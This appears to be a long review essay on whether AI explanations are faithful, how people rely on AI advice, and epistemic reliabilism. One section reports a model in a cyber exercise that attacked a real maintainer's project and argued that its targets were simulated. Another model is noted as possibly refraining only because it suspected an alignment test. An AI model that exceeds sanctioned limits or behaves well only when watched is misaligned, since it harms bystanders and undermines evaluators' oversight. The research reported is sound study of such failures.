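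Success with planted hints may not carry over to other influences either. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved faithfulness by 35 percentage points on questions with hints but by only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions. They had more success training models on the results of their own prompt-editing experiments. The models became better at predicting how an edit would change their behaviour, including in kinds of conversation they hadn't been trained on.

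To test whether this meant the models had learned to introspect, the researchers trained two small models, each on data about itself and on the same kind of data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so there was no sign that either had special access to its own workings. When the researchers trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words, the explanations helped weaker models predict that behaviour but misled stronger ones, because they often contained confident, specific claims that were false. A model's statement that it would have answered differently therefore needs the same testing as anyone else's prediction.

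### Adding 36 and 59

Even without a hint, a model's account of how it reached a correct answer can be wrong. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that it runs two calculations in parallel, one estimating the size of the total and the other adding 6 and 9 to get the last digit, 5. The model combines the results to get 95. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

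Carrying the 1 is a valid way to add, and it gives 95. The description probably comes from the many explanations of addition in the model's training data, which teach people how to add and don't describe how a network does it. Other models don't seem to add by carrying either. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix. It proposes that the models add by manipulating these helices, much as the small networks trained on clock arithmetic combine rotations.

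The difference matters for the broader versions of safety, which also consider similar sums. Suppose, to simplify, that a model picks the number closest to its estimate that has the right last digit. If the correct answer is 95, an estimate of 92 leads to 95, but an estimate of 89 leads to 85. The model will always be right if the last digit is right and the estimate is never off by more than 4. So to find out whether it could easily have gone wrong, we would look for sums on which its estimates are poor. Someone who believed the model's own account would look instead for sums with a lot of carrying, and might test hundreds of them without finding any on which the estimates are poor.

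### Telling a model that its target is real

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks in an artificial exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project maintained by a real person who was not part of the exercise. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, its stated reasoning described the people it was targeting as simulated characters.

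If the model attacked for that reason, it should have stopped on learning that the maintainer was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the scenario with simulated responses, so that nothing the model did could affect anyone. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the model was using the real internet. They then either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

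After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it continued the task, it went on with the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in only 3 of 25 runs, though they note that such an instruction would normally come from the user or the system's operator, not from a summary.

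The model's answers to direct questions were thus fairly sensitive to the evidence about the maintainer, while its decision to attack was not. Nozick's point about the grandmother's method applies here too. A model's answers to questions about a person don't show whether facts about that person affect what it does while working on something else. To find out, we have to change the facts it is given and watch what it does.

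There are two ways to interpret the model's claim that its targets were simulated. The attack may have depended on this claim, and the model kept making it despite the evidence. This fits some replays, in which Mythos 5 wrote that the maintainer was simulated after reading that he was real. Or the model may have been going to attack with or without the claim, which better fits the many other replays in which it attacked without considering real-world harm at all. On either interpretation, the claim gives us no reason to think that the model would have spared someone it knew to be real.

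The reasons it gave were also poor. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But people who use such assistants have these files too, so the file is hardly evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated rather than real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think it probably comes from training that rewards completing tasks, though they had no access to the training data and describe their evidence for this as indirect.

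In the original incident, the claim that the maintainer was simulated was false, so it could be neither sensitive nor safe. In an ordinary exercise where the targets really are simulated, a model that makes the same claim is right. But if it would also have made the claim about a real person, it is right only because its operators happened to put it in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators take harmful behaviour seriously even when a model correctly states that its surroundings are simulated.

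In the replays, six of the seven models often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. The finding depends partly on the question, because the mismatch was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and didn't attack, but its reasoning more often included the suspicion that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it would behave as intended. If that suspicion stopped it from attacking, it might attack when it doesn't suspect a test.

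These results come from simulated cybersecurity tasks and may not apply to other kinds of work. Järviniemi and colleagues also relied heavily on the models' stated reasoning, which is awkward in a study of whether stated reasoning can be trusted. The main comparison, between what Mythos 5 did and what it answered, avoids this problem because it doesn't require us to believe the model's reasoning or its answers.

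### Rationalisations and idealised models

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, argue that many explanations of AI systems are like the rationalisations people give when their stated reasons had nothing to do with why they acted. They mean methods that leave an opaque system as it is and build a second, simpler model to explain its outputs. LIME, for example, makes many slightly altered copies of an input, runs the system on them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights serve as an explanation of the original output.

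Babic and Cohen object that explanations from a second, simpler model are not unique, are produced after the fact, and come from methods that are "insincere-by-design". Different simple models can fit the same output, and none of them need reflect how the system actually produced it. A Canadian bill introduced in 2022 would have entitled people to an explanation containing "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction", and a second model may not identify those factors.

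Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, had already replied to objections of this kind. Fleisher thinks they rest on the facts that explanatory models work differently from the systems they explain and sometimes give different outputs. But the same is true of many good scientific models. For example, the ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract each other. No real gas is like that, yet the law helps us understand why squeezing a gas raises its pressure. If idealised models can give genuine understanding of gases, they can do the same for neural networks.

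Sensitivity depends on what a system would have output in other cases, so a simple model that correctly predicts those outputs is useful evidence of sensitivity, however it calculates them. This is a good reply to the objection that explanatory models work differently from the systems they explain. An explanation can also come after the output. The mechanic who finds a working float in Roxanne's fuel tank looks at it after the gauge has given its readings, and the explanation is no worse for that. Several explanations of one output need not conflict, because the output may depend on several things. The objection that models work differently is more serious for explanationists, because a model that merely predicts a system's report of a disease may not show how the system got from the disease to the report.

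Differences in output are harder to excuse. Suppose LIME's simple model agrees with an X-ray system on 970 of 1,000 altered copies of a sick patient's film, and only 30 copies show clear lungs. The simple model could be wrong about all 30, which are the best evidence of what the system would have reported if the patient had been healthy. Physicists know that the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate at high pressures and low temperatures, so they know when not to use it. But we often don't know where a simplified model of a neural network fails until we run the network itself on the cases we care about. Fleisher's argument shows that an unfaithful model *can* explain a system, but we still have to check whether a particular model gets the relevant cases right.

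Babic and Cohen prefer systems simple enough to understand directly, such as short decision trees, even if this means losing some accuracy. Fleisher cites Cynthia Rudin's argument that such systems are no less accurate for many purposes, though developers often disagree about tasks such as image recognition. The explanation of a simple system is the rule it follows, so the explanation can't be unfaithful. But this guarantees only the system link. Rule B is about as simple as a system can be, and its correct reports of disease are still insensitive.

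## Whether explanations help people accept right outputs and reject wrong ones

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if the reader responds to it correctly. Suppose a doctor accepts every report from rule A, which is based on clouding in the patient's lungs. The doctor's beliefs about who is ill are then exactly as sensitive as the rule's reports. But the doctor also believes, for each patient, that the rule is right, and that belief is insensitive because the doctor would have accepted the report even if it had been wrong.

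People are often supposed to catch an AI system's mistakes. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, points out that rules such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems, so a person usually makes the final decision. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, treat trusting something as relying on it without checking it much. This leads to an apparent paradox, in which patients can trust a doctor who uses an AI system only if they trust the doctor not to trust the system completely. They argue that explanations may help justify the patients' trust in the doctor and the system together, but not the doctor's trust in the system.

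### Measuring discrimination

We can measure how well people tell right outputs from wrong ones by their *discrimination*:

discrimination = P(accept | output is right) − P(accept | output is wrong)

In Roush's terms, the first probability is the adherence of the belief that the output is right, and 1 minus the second is that belief's sensitivity. Someone who accepts everything or decides by tossing a coin has a discrimination of 0.

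Suppose a system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 800 right. Without explanations, people accept 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. With persuasive explanations, they accept 96% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones.

| | Without explanations | With persuasive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 800 | 720 | 768 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 200 | 160 | 180 |
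| Agreement with the system | 88.0% | 94.8% |
| Discrimination | 10 points | 6 points |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| People's final answers that are right | 76.0% | 78.8% |

With the explanations, people agree with the system more and are worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but their final answers improve. Of the 120 answers they rejected without explanations, 80 were right, so rejecting fewer improves their accuracy. They would be right even more often, 80% of the time, if they accepted every answer. We therefore can't tell from a study that reports only agreement or final accuracy whether explanations helped people recognise mistakes.

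Accepting a wrong output is usually called *over-reliance*, and rejecting a right one is called *under-reliance*. In the example, over-reliance rises from 80% to 90% of wrong answers, while under-reliance falls from 10% to 4% of right ones. But researchers don't all use these terms the same way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, describes three competing schemes. Switching from one's own wrong answer to the system's right one is appropriate reliance under the first scheme, but "beneficial over-reliance" under another.

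### Reliance without explanations

Buijsman argues that an accurate system may not lead to accurate decisions, because people rely on it too little or too much. As an example of relying too little, he cites *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), in which 200 people each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. After each judgement, they saw a system's prediction and could change their answer.

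Half of the participants saw predictions without explanations. They switched to the system's answer 29.6% of the time when they had been wrong and the system was right, and 28.1% of the time when they had been right and the system was wrong. Their discrimination, the difference between these rates, was only about 1.5 points. Their accuracy fell from 55.5% before they saw the predictions to 53.9% afterwards.

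Buijsman blames this on people ignoring a system that was 86% accurate, but that figure is for the system's performance in general. Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that the system was wrong on half of them, and anyone who always followed it would have scored 50%. Participants therefore lost little by keeping their own answers, and their problem was that they couldn't tell when to switch to the system's.

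For too much reliance, Buijsman turns to Dell’Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, who hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters worked alone, while others received recommendations from a system and knew roughly how accurate it was. The results for the last 32 applications, adjusted for differences between the recruiters, were:

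| System's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No system | – | 72.3% |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% |
| Almost 100% | 85% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% system spent about 30 seconds on each application. Those with no system spent about 20 seconds, and those with the 85% system spent slightly less than that. Dell'Acqua concludes that a better system can lead to worse decisions by making people less attentive.

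The difference in time is clear, but the recruiters with the weaker system were right only one percentage point more often, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The gap came close to significance only on a scale that also factored in the recruiters' confidence. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, adds that the instructions described the two systems in different words as well as different numbers. For example, one had performed "very well" and the other "well", so we can't tell which difference mattered.

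Collins is more struck that recruiters using an 85% accurate system made decisions that were only 74% accurate. Even the recruiters who knew their system was almost never wrong went against it 15% of the time. He would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one, which makes sense if accuracy is all we care about.

People also seem to adjust too little to how accurate a system is. Buijsman describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which people told a system was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, while those told it was 60% accurate agreed 75% of the time.

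### Adding explanations

The other half of Schemmer and colleagues' participants also saw which words in each review had most influenced the prediction, as estimated by LIME. When they initially disagreed with the prediction, they switched to it 38.9% of the time if it was right and 30.6% of the time if it was wrong. That gap of about 8 points compares with 1.5 points for the group without explanations. We would want explanations to widen the gap, but the evidence that they did is weak. The increase in switching to right predictions was only just significant (p = 0.05), and the group's final accuracy of 56.3% was not significantly higher than the other group's.

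Language models can now write explanations that are much easier to read than a list of influential words. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these explanations help. It asked 320 people to predict either whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a short description of the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that was right about 67% to 76% of the time on these tasks. Some participants got no explanation, while the others got one written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

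None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy. Participants who saw neutral explanations followed the predictions significantly more often than those who saw none. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. This result comes from an unplanned analysis, so it needs repeating, but it matches the example of persuasive explanations above. About 30% of the participants who saw no explanation or a neutral one did better than the system, compared with about 23% of those who saw a persuasive one, though that difference could be due to chance.

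A more recent experiment shows why we need to examine right and wrong advice separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance (following right advice or overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The gain came from following right advice more often, and the researchers warn against taking it as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

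Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions alone, then saw a system's answer, and finally saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, when they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose over the three stages. The researchers had told them that the system was right about 76% of the time. If the system was that accurate on these questions, participants would have done much better by accepting every answer.

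These results fit those of a 2022 meta-analysis, also by Schemmer and colleagues, which Marusich and colleagues cite. It found that explanations based on features or rules often don't improve decisions more than the prediction alone does. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that making people think harder before they accept an answer reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. If people become equally reluctant to accept right and wrong answers, their ability to tell the two apart stays the same.

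### Predicting what the system would have output

An explanation might fail to help because people don't use it well, or because it doesn't tell them how the system works. Researchers can test the second possibility by checking whether people who have read the explanation can predict what the system would output if the input were different. An explanation that lets readers do this has *counterfactual simulatability*.

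*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim and explains that "all aquatic animals swim". A reader would expect the model to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, whether or not starfish swim.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test and used it to measure two things. *Precision* is how often the reader's predictions are correct, counting only the altered inputs for which the explanation allows a prediction. *Generality* reflects how widely the explanation applies beyond the original input. "All aquatic animals swim" allows predictions about many animals, while "dolphins have strong tails" allows few.

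A reader might predict the model's answer about starfish correctly without any explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has a predictor guess the answer to an altered question twice, first from the original question and answer alone, and then with the explanation as well:

gain = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | without explanation)

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, accuracy rises by 10 percentage points. Since 30% of the predictions were wrong without explanations, the explanations have removed a third of the errors.

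Studies conflict on whether language models' explanations of their own answers help others predict their behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, every tested model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour, by 3.8 to 10.8 points. The best explanations removed about a third of the errors. But when Karvonen and colleagues tried this with unusual behaviour and mistakes in ordinary conversations, explanations from two of Alibaba's Qwen models did not help any of five predictors, which ranged from a small Google model to Claude Opus 4.8.

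The difference may be due to the tasks. Mayne and colleagues asked models to classify cases described by a table of features, so an explanation could list the features that mattered and a predictor could check whether they had changed. An open-ended conversation has no such table, and the cause of a mistake may be as minor as the names of a function's inputs. The predictors in both studies were language models, so neither study shows how much the explanations would help people.

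Buijsman cites several studies in which seeing feature scores or counterfactual explanations didn't make people better at predicting a system's outputs. He infers that these explanations didn't make the systems any less opaque, so the studies are weak evidence about what would happen if people really understood the system. This is a reasonable reply to many of the negative results, but understanding may not be enough. Marusich and colleagues describe an experiment by Martens and colleagues in which stories written by a language model greatly improved people's understanding of a system's reasoning but didn't change how often they agreed with the system. People could still have accepted more right outputs and fewer wrong ones, but the agreement rate alone doesn't show whether they did.

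Predicting a system's outputs is also different from judging whether they are right. Someone who knows that rule B goes by the ward's marker can predict its report for every film. But ten of the 500 films with the marker came from healthy patients, and knowing the rule doesn't help this person find those ten, which would require looking at the lungs.

### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

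*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations rarely help a person working with an AI system do better than the system alone, because most explanations don't help the person check the answer. Suppose a system reports which of four exits a maze leads to. If it explains its answer by listing the parts of the maze that most influenced the output, we still have to solve the maze ourselves. A line drawn from the entrance to the exit would be easier to check, because we only have to see whether it crosses a wall.

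The line would be just as useful if the system had guessed the exit and drawn the route afterwards. An explanation that lets us check an answer doesn't have to be faithful, because we aren't using it as evidence of how the system works. For the same reason, we can't use it to predict how the system would do on other mazes.

Buijsman cites two studies, by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and de Jong and colleagues (2025), in which explanations designed to make checking easier reduced over-reliance and improved overall performance. He also describes an experiment by Spatola (2024) in which people solved reasoning puzzles with help from a chatbot. Those who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and continued to rely on it just as much when it began to make more mistakes.

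Here explanations reduced reliance, while in Marusich and colleagues' experiment they increased it. One possible reason is that people can follow the steps of a puzzle's solution and find the wrong step, but they can't do this with reasons for expecting a student to pass a course. "She studies for five hours a week and has never failed a class" may be true whether or not she passes, so a reader can confirm it and still accept a wrong prediction.

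Even for problems with checkable steps, explanations don't always help. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates to judge whether language models' answers to competition mathematics problems were right. The students were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% of the time when they also saw the model's reasoning. With about 150 judgements of each kind, that difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that seeing the reasoning helped.

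Zhu and colleagues also gave the task to three language models. When the models had to judge immediately, seeing the reasoning raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. When they could first work on the problem briefly, it raised their accuracy only from 85.0% to 90.8%. An explanation seems to help most when it provides reasoning that the reader couldn't or didn't work out alone. The students could mostly solve the problems themselves, so they had less to gain.

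The researchers then used these language models to judge answers from seven others, including Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3. They gave equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a judge couldn't score well just by accepting everything. The more accurate an answering model was, the less its reasoning tended to help the judges, mainly because they missed more of its mistakes. This may be partly because better models get only the harder questions wrong, and those mistakes are harder to spot. The scoring partly allows for this by separating answers the judges could assess correctly without the reasoning from those they couldn't.

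Training models to give answers that people prefer may also make mistakes harder to notice. Zhu and colleagues looked at wrong answers to school mathematics problems that judges would have accepted without seeing any reasoning. When the judges saw reasoning from one small model, Tulu 3.1, they rejected 72% of these answers before the model had this training and only 60% afterwards. The researchers think the training made the model's reasoning more fluent, and so more convincing when it was wrong.

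Rewriting the reasoning in simpler language or numbered steps didn't reliably help the judges, but adding new information did. For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues compared each solution with several alternatives and rewrote it to point out where they differed. For factual questions, they had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each claim and mark those that appeared false. Both methods raised the judges' score with every model tested, by 2 to 9 percentage points.

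People who look beyond an explanation may also be more sceptical. In a fact-checking study, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the AI's explanations more tended to report relying on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on it less. The study doesn't show which came first, and people who already distrust a system have more reason to look at the evidence.

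When a second model fact-checks the first, its marks can help a reader tell right outputs from wrong ones without showing how the first model reached its answer. The reader then depends on the second model being right where the first was wrong. If both models learned the same falsehood from similar training data, the second will leave it unmarked, and the reader will be more confident of it than before.

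## What can be known from accurate systems without an explanation

Explanations often fail to help people recognise an AI system's mistakes, so it matters what people can learn from a system without an explanation. A hospital may have good evidence that an X-ray system is right 98% of the time but not know how it works. People usually defend relying on such a system by building on Goldman's view that a belief is justified when a reliable process produces it.

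### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend a version of this view for computer simulations, which they call *computational reliabilism*. They hold that a belief about a simulation's results is justified if it was produced by a reliable simulation, meaning one that tends to give trustworthy results and hasn't just been right once. Justifying a result by following the calculation would require access to every step and enough time to check them all. Someone who understands a computer's circuits could do this for a program that prints "hello world", but nobody could do it for a simulation of an epidemic. If justified belief required it, we would have to reject most of what computers have contributed to science.

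Goldman's theory doesn't require people to have any reason to think that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do ask researchers for such reasons, and they describe four kinds of evidence:

- **Verification and validation:** Verification tests whether the program correctly solves the mathematical model. Validation compares its results with measurements.
- **Robustness analysis:** Researchers see whether models built in different ways give the same result. For example, Ajelli and colleagues compared an epidemic model that simulates individual Italians with one that simulates whole populations connected by travel.
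- **Past use:** Researchers look at where similar programs have succeeded and failed.
- **Expert judgement:** Durán and Formanek consider this weak on its own, because one expert's opinion can be idiosyncratic.

Each kind of evidence has to be reliable too. Two epidemic models might agree only because they share a false assumption. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends, which is the problem Roxanne had with her fuel gauge.

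In *Why reliabilism is not enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) think that people who use machine learning have adopted reliabilism without noticing. They compare a trained network to an expert bird-watcher who recognises a flycatcher at a glance. The expert knows what the bird is, even though they can't describe everything that went on in their brain, while a novice who guesses correctly does not know.

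Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply computational reliabilism to medicine. They imagine an opaque system that calculates doses of chemotherapy and argue that doctors are justified in believing a dose is right if the system is reliable. They also argue that explanations don't solve the problem of opacity. A heat map, for example, comes from another program, and if that program is also opaque, a doctor who trusts the map is still relying on an opaque program.

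This is a good reason to test programs that explain other programs. But on Durán and Jongsma's own theory, we can justifiably rely on an opaque program once tests show it is reliable, and that should include a program that draws heat maps. They accept something close to this, since they add transparency to the list of things that can support a system's reliability. So computational reliabilism gives us reason to think we can sometimes manage without explanations, but no reason to avoid them.

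### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex London has argued that medicine already manages without explanations. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this an argument from consistency, on which we should hold AI systems to the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies people's moods. Plausible explanations have also led doctors to harm their patients. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, which clinical trials eventually showed to be false. London concludes that when we know so little about causes, careful testing is a better guide than an explanation. Patients could die if we choose a less accurate system because we can explain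 it.

This is a strong argument against refusing to use well-tested systems. But drug trials and X-ray reports support different kinds of belief. A trial can show that aspirin relieves most people's headaches, and a doctor can prescribe it for that reason without believing that it will relieve this patient's. A doctor who accepts a report of disease believes that this particular patient has it. The system's record can justify great confidence in that belief, but that isn't always enough for knowledge, as with the belief that a lottery ticket will lose.

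A justified belief is also not always enough to decide what to do. In an example from Durán and Jongsma, a reliable algorithm detects that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. Two doctors accept the prediction and want to keep the baby safe, but one gives antibiotics immediately, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, gives the name "Validation View" to the position that proper testing is enough to justify using a system's output. Holm objects that testing is not enough when doctors and patients make decisions together. Suppose a well-tested system recommends that a patient with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Before agreeing, she will want to know why this is likely to work better than the alternatives, and she can't learn that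 from the system's accuracy. But her question is about the treatment, so her doctor might be able to answer it from ordinary medical evidence without knowing how the system reached its recommendation.

### The Blue Bus case

The Blue Bus case tests whether accuracy is enough for a belief about a particular event. A court that blames the Blue Bus company for a crash just because it runs 80% of the city's buses has a 0.8 probability of being right. Now suppose Blue Bus and Red Bus run equal numbers of buses, and a witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time testifies that the bus was blue. The probability is still 0.8, yet many people think the court may rely on the witness but not on the company's share of the buses.

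David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) explain the difference in terms of sensitivity. If a red bus had caused the crash, Blue Bus would still have run 80% of the buses, so a court that goes by the companies' shares would still have blamed Blue Bus. The witness would probably have reported a red bus, so a court that goes by the witness will blame Blue Bus for only 20% of the crashes that red buses cause. The witness doesn't meet Roush's 95% threshold, but Enoch and his co-authors require only that the person would *most probably* not have held the belief if it were false.

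They don't think courts should care about knowledge for its own sake. They object to convicting people on statistics alone because it weakens the incentive to obey the law. In another standard example, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and there is no evidence of who refused. If the court will convict everyone in the yard because each is 99% likely to be guilty, a prisoner who expects this can't avoid conviction by refusing to join in.

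One reply is that we should judge a method by its accuracy over many cases, but that accuracy depends on which cases we count. The rule "convict everyone who was in the yard" gives correct verdicts on 99 of the 100 prisoners, which is better than most methods could do, but it is wrong about the only innocent one. If we also count 10,000 people in the nearby town, whom the rule correctly clears, it is right about 10,099 people out of 10,100. A developer can similarly make an X-ray system look good by testing it on many healthy people whom nobody would have suspected of being ill.

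### Outputs that resemble statistics and outputs that resemble measurements

The court's belief about Blue Bus depends on a statistic, but so does the witness's testimony, which depends on how often such witnesses get colours right. The important difference is whether the evidence would have changed if the facts of the particular case had been different. So the outputs of machine learning systems need not all be like the court's belief, even though these systems find statistical patterns in data.

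Suppose you ask a language model whether a certain restaurant is open on Mondays. The model might answer no because most restaurants of that kind close on Mondays, in which case it would have given the same answer even if this one were open. Or it might look up the restaurant's current opening hours, in which case its answer depends on them. Both answers could use the same words. If nearly all the restaurants in a test were closed on Mondays, you couldn't tell from the model's good record which kind of answer you had.

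The two X-ray rules differ in the same way. Rule A is like the witness because it responds to the patient's lungs. For patients on the ward, rule B is like the companies' shares. It reports disease for all of them and is usually right because 98% of them are ill.

At UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), John Greco discussed several models of how people might gain knowledge from generative AI, including one that treats it as an external instrument. Greco suggested different models may suit different technologies. The restaurant example suggests we may need different models even for one system, depending on how it reached a particular answer.

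### Doctors who cannot check an output

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that even a very reliable system can leave doctors without knowledge. In their example, an opaque system predicts a patient's risk that her breast cancer will return. Her doctor has evidence that the system works reliably and forms a true belief from its output. We can set out the argument as follows:

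1. The system is opaque and could malfunction, the doctor can't check whether its output is correct, and the stakes are high.
2. In these circumstances, the doctor's belief could easily be false *relative to the doctor's perspective*, despite the evidence that the system is reliable.
3. Knowledge requires that a belief could not easily be false relative to the believer's perspective, a condition they call Safety*.
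4. So the doctor doesn't know.

Sosa's version of safety depends on how easily the system could in fact have gone wrong, whether or not the doctor can tell. If engineers maintain the system so well that it couldn't easily have malfunctioned, the doctor's belief can be safe in this sense. Safety* is stricter because it depends on the doctor's perspective, specifically on what the doctor is in a position to rule out.

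One objection is that this standard would rule out too much. Doctors can't personally check the machine that counts a patient's blood cells either, and mistakes about blood counts can be just as serious. Schmidt and colleagues could answer that laboratory staff regularly test such machines on samples with known values, so somebody would probably notice a fault. But a hospital could also test the cancer system on old cases with known outcomes, without being able to explain any of its predictions. If these tests are enough to give the doctor knowledge, then the problem in the original example was that nobody could check the system, and its opacity mattered only because it made checking harder.

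It is also unclear why high stakes should prevent knowledge, since they don't make a malfunction more likely. They might require the doctor to rule out more remote possibilities, just as Roush's thresholds depend on how bad a mistake would be. But then a researcher who uses the prediction only to compile statistics could know the patient's risk when the doctor, with the same evidence, does not. Some philosophers accept this consequence. Others say the doctor knows but should still get more evidence before acting.

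Predictions of risk also raise a problem even when the system works properly. If the system gives a patient a 12% risk and her cancer returns, this doesn't show that the prediction was false. To test such predictions, we have to see whether cancer returns in about 12 of every 100 patients who get that figure. It could do so even if half of them really had a 2% risk and the other half a 22% risk. So a system can pass this test perfectly and still give every one of those patients a poor estimate.

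### Whether generative AI could easily have been wrong

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that systems such as chatbots are reliable but unsafe. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is appropriate to rely on something only if it could not easily fail to do what we are relying on it to do.
2. Knowledge similarly requires a belief that could not easily have been false.
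3. Generative AI usually gives true answers, but could easily give false ones.
4. So someone who believes an answer *only* because generative AI gave it doesn't know that it is true.

Pritchard illustrates the difference between reliability and safety with a parachute that opens 99% of the time but, because of a design flaw, comes close to failing every time. Nobody should trust it. Parachutists carry a reserve so that a failure of the main parachute won't easily kill them. Similarly, Pritchard thinks people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they have independent support for its output.

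The third premise is the most doubtful. In its favour, Pritchard notes that generative AI produces *hallucinations*, false statements presented as fact, such as references to sources that don't exist. When users object, it usually admits the mistake at once. Pritchard takes this as a sign of what Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference". On this view, generative AI isn't trying to tell the truth or to deceive anyone. It gives true answers by default because it has learned to imitate experts, but nothing stops it from giving false ones.

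Indifference to the truth doesn't make a source unsafe, however. A thermometer doesn't care about the temperature, but its readings can still be safe. Pritchard compares generative AI to a thermometer when arguing that the AI has no beliefs. Quickly admitting a mistake isn't good evidence of indifference, because a person who misremembered a date may do the same.

Hallucinations show that some answers are false, but not that the true answers could easily have been false. Consider two imaginary systems, each of which answers 99% of questions correctly. The erratic system has a 1% chance of error each time it answers any question. The consistent system always answers the same 990 of 1,000 questions correctly and the other ten incorrectly. If we ask each question once, both will give about ten wrong answers. If we ask each question ten times, the erratic system will give at least one wrong answer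 to about 96 of the questions, while the consistent system will still get only ten wrong.

The erratic system is like Pritchard's parachute, because any of its true answers might have been false. The consistent system's true answers are safe on Sosa's version of the condition. On the broader versions, which also consider similar questions, their safety depends on which ten questions the system gets wrong. If all ten are about obscure court cases, they don't make an answer about the capital of France unsafe.

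Real systems are probably somewhere in between, and we can find out more by asking the same question repeatedly and in different words. So Pritchard's third premise may be true of some questions and false of others. The argument is more convincing when applied to users who can't tell these questions apart, because their method is to believe whatever the system answers, which could easily lead them to a false belief on another question.

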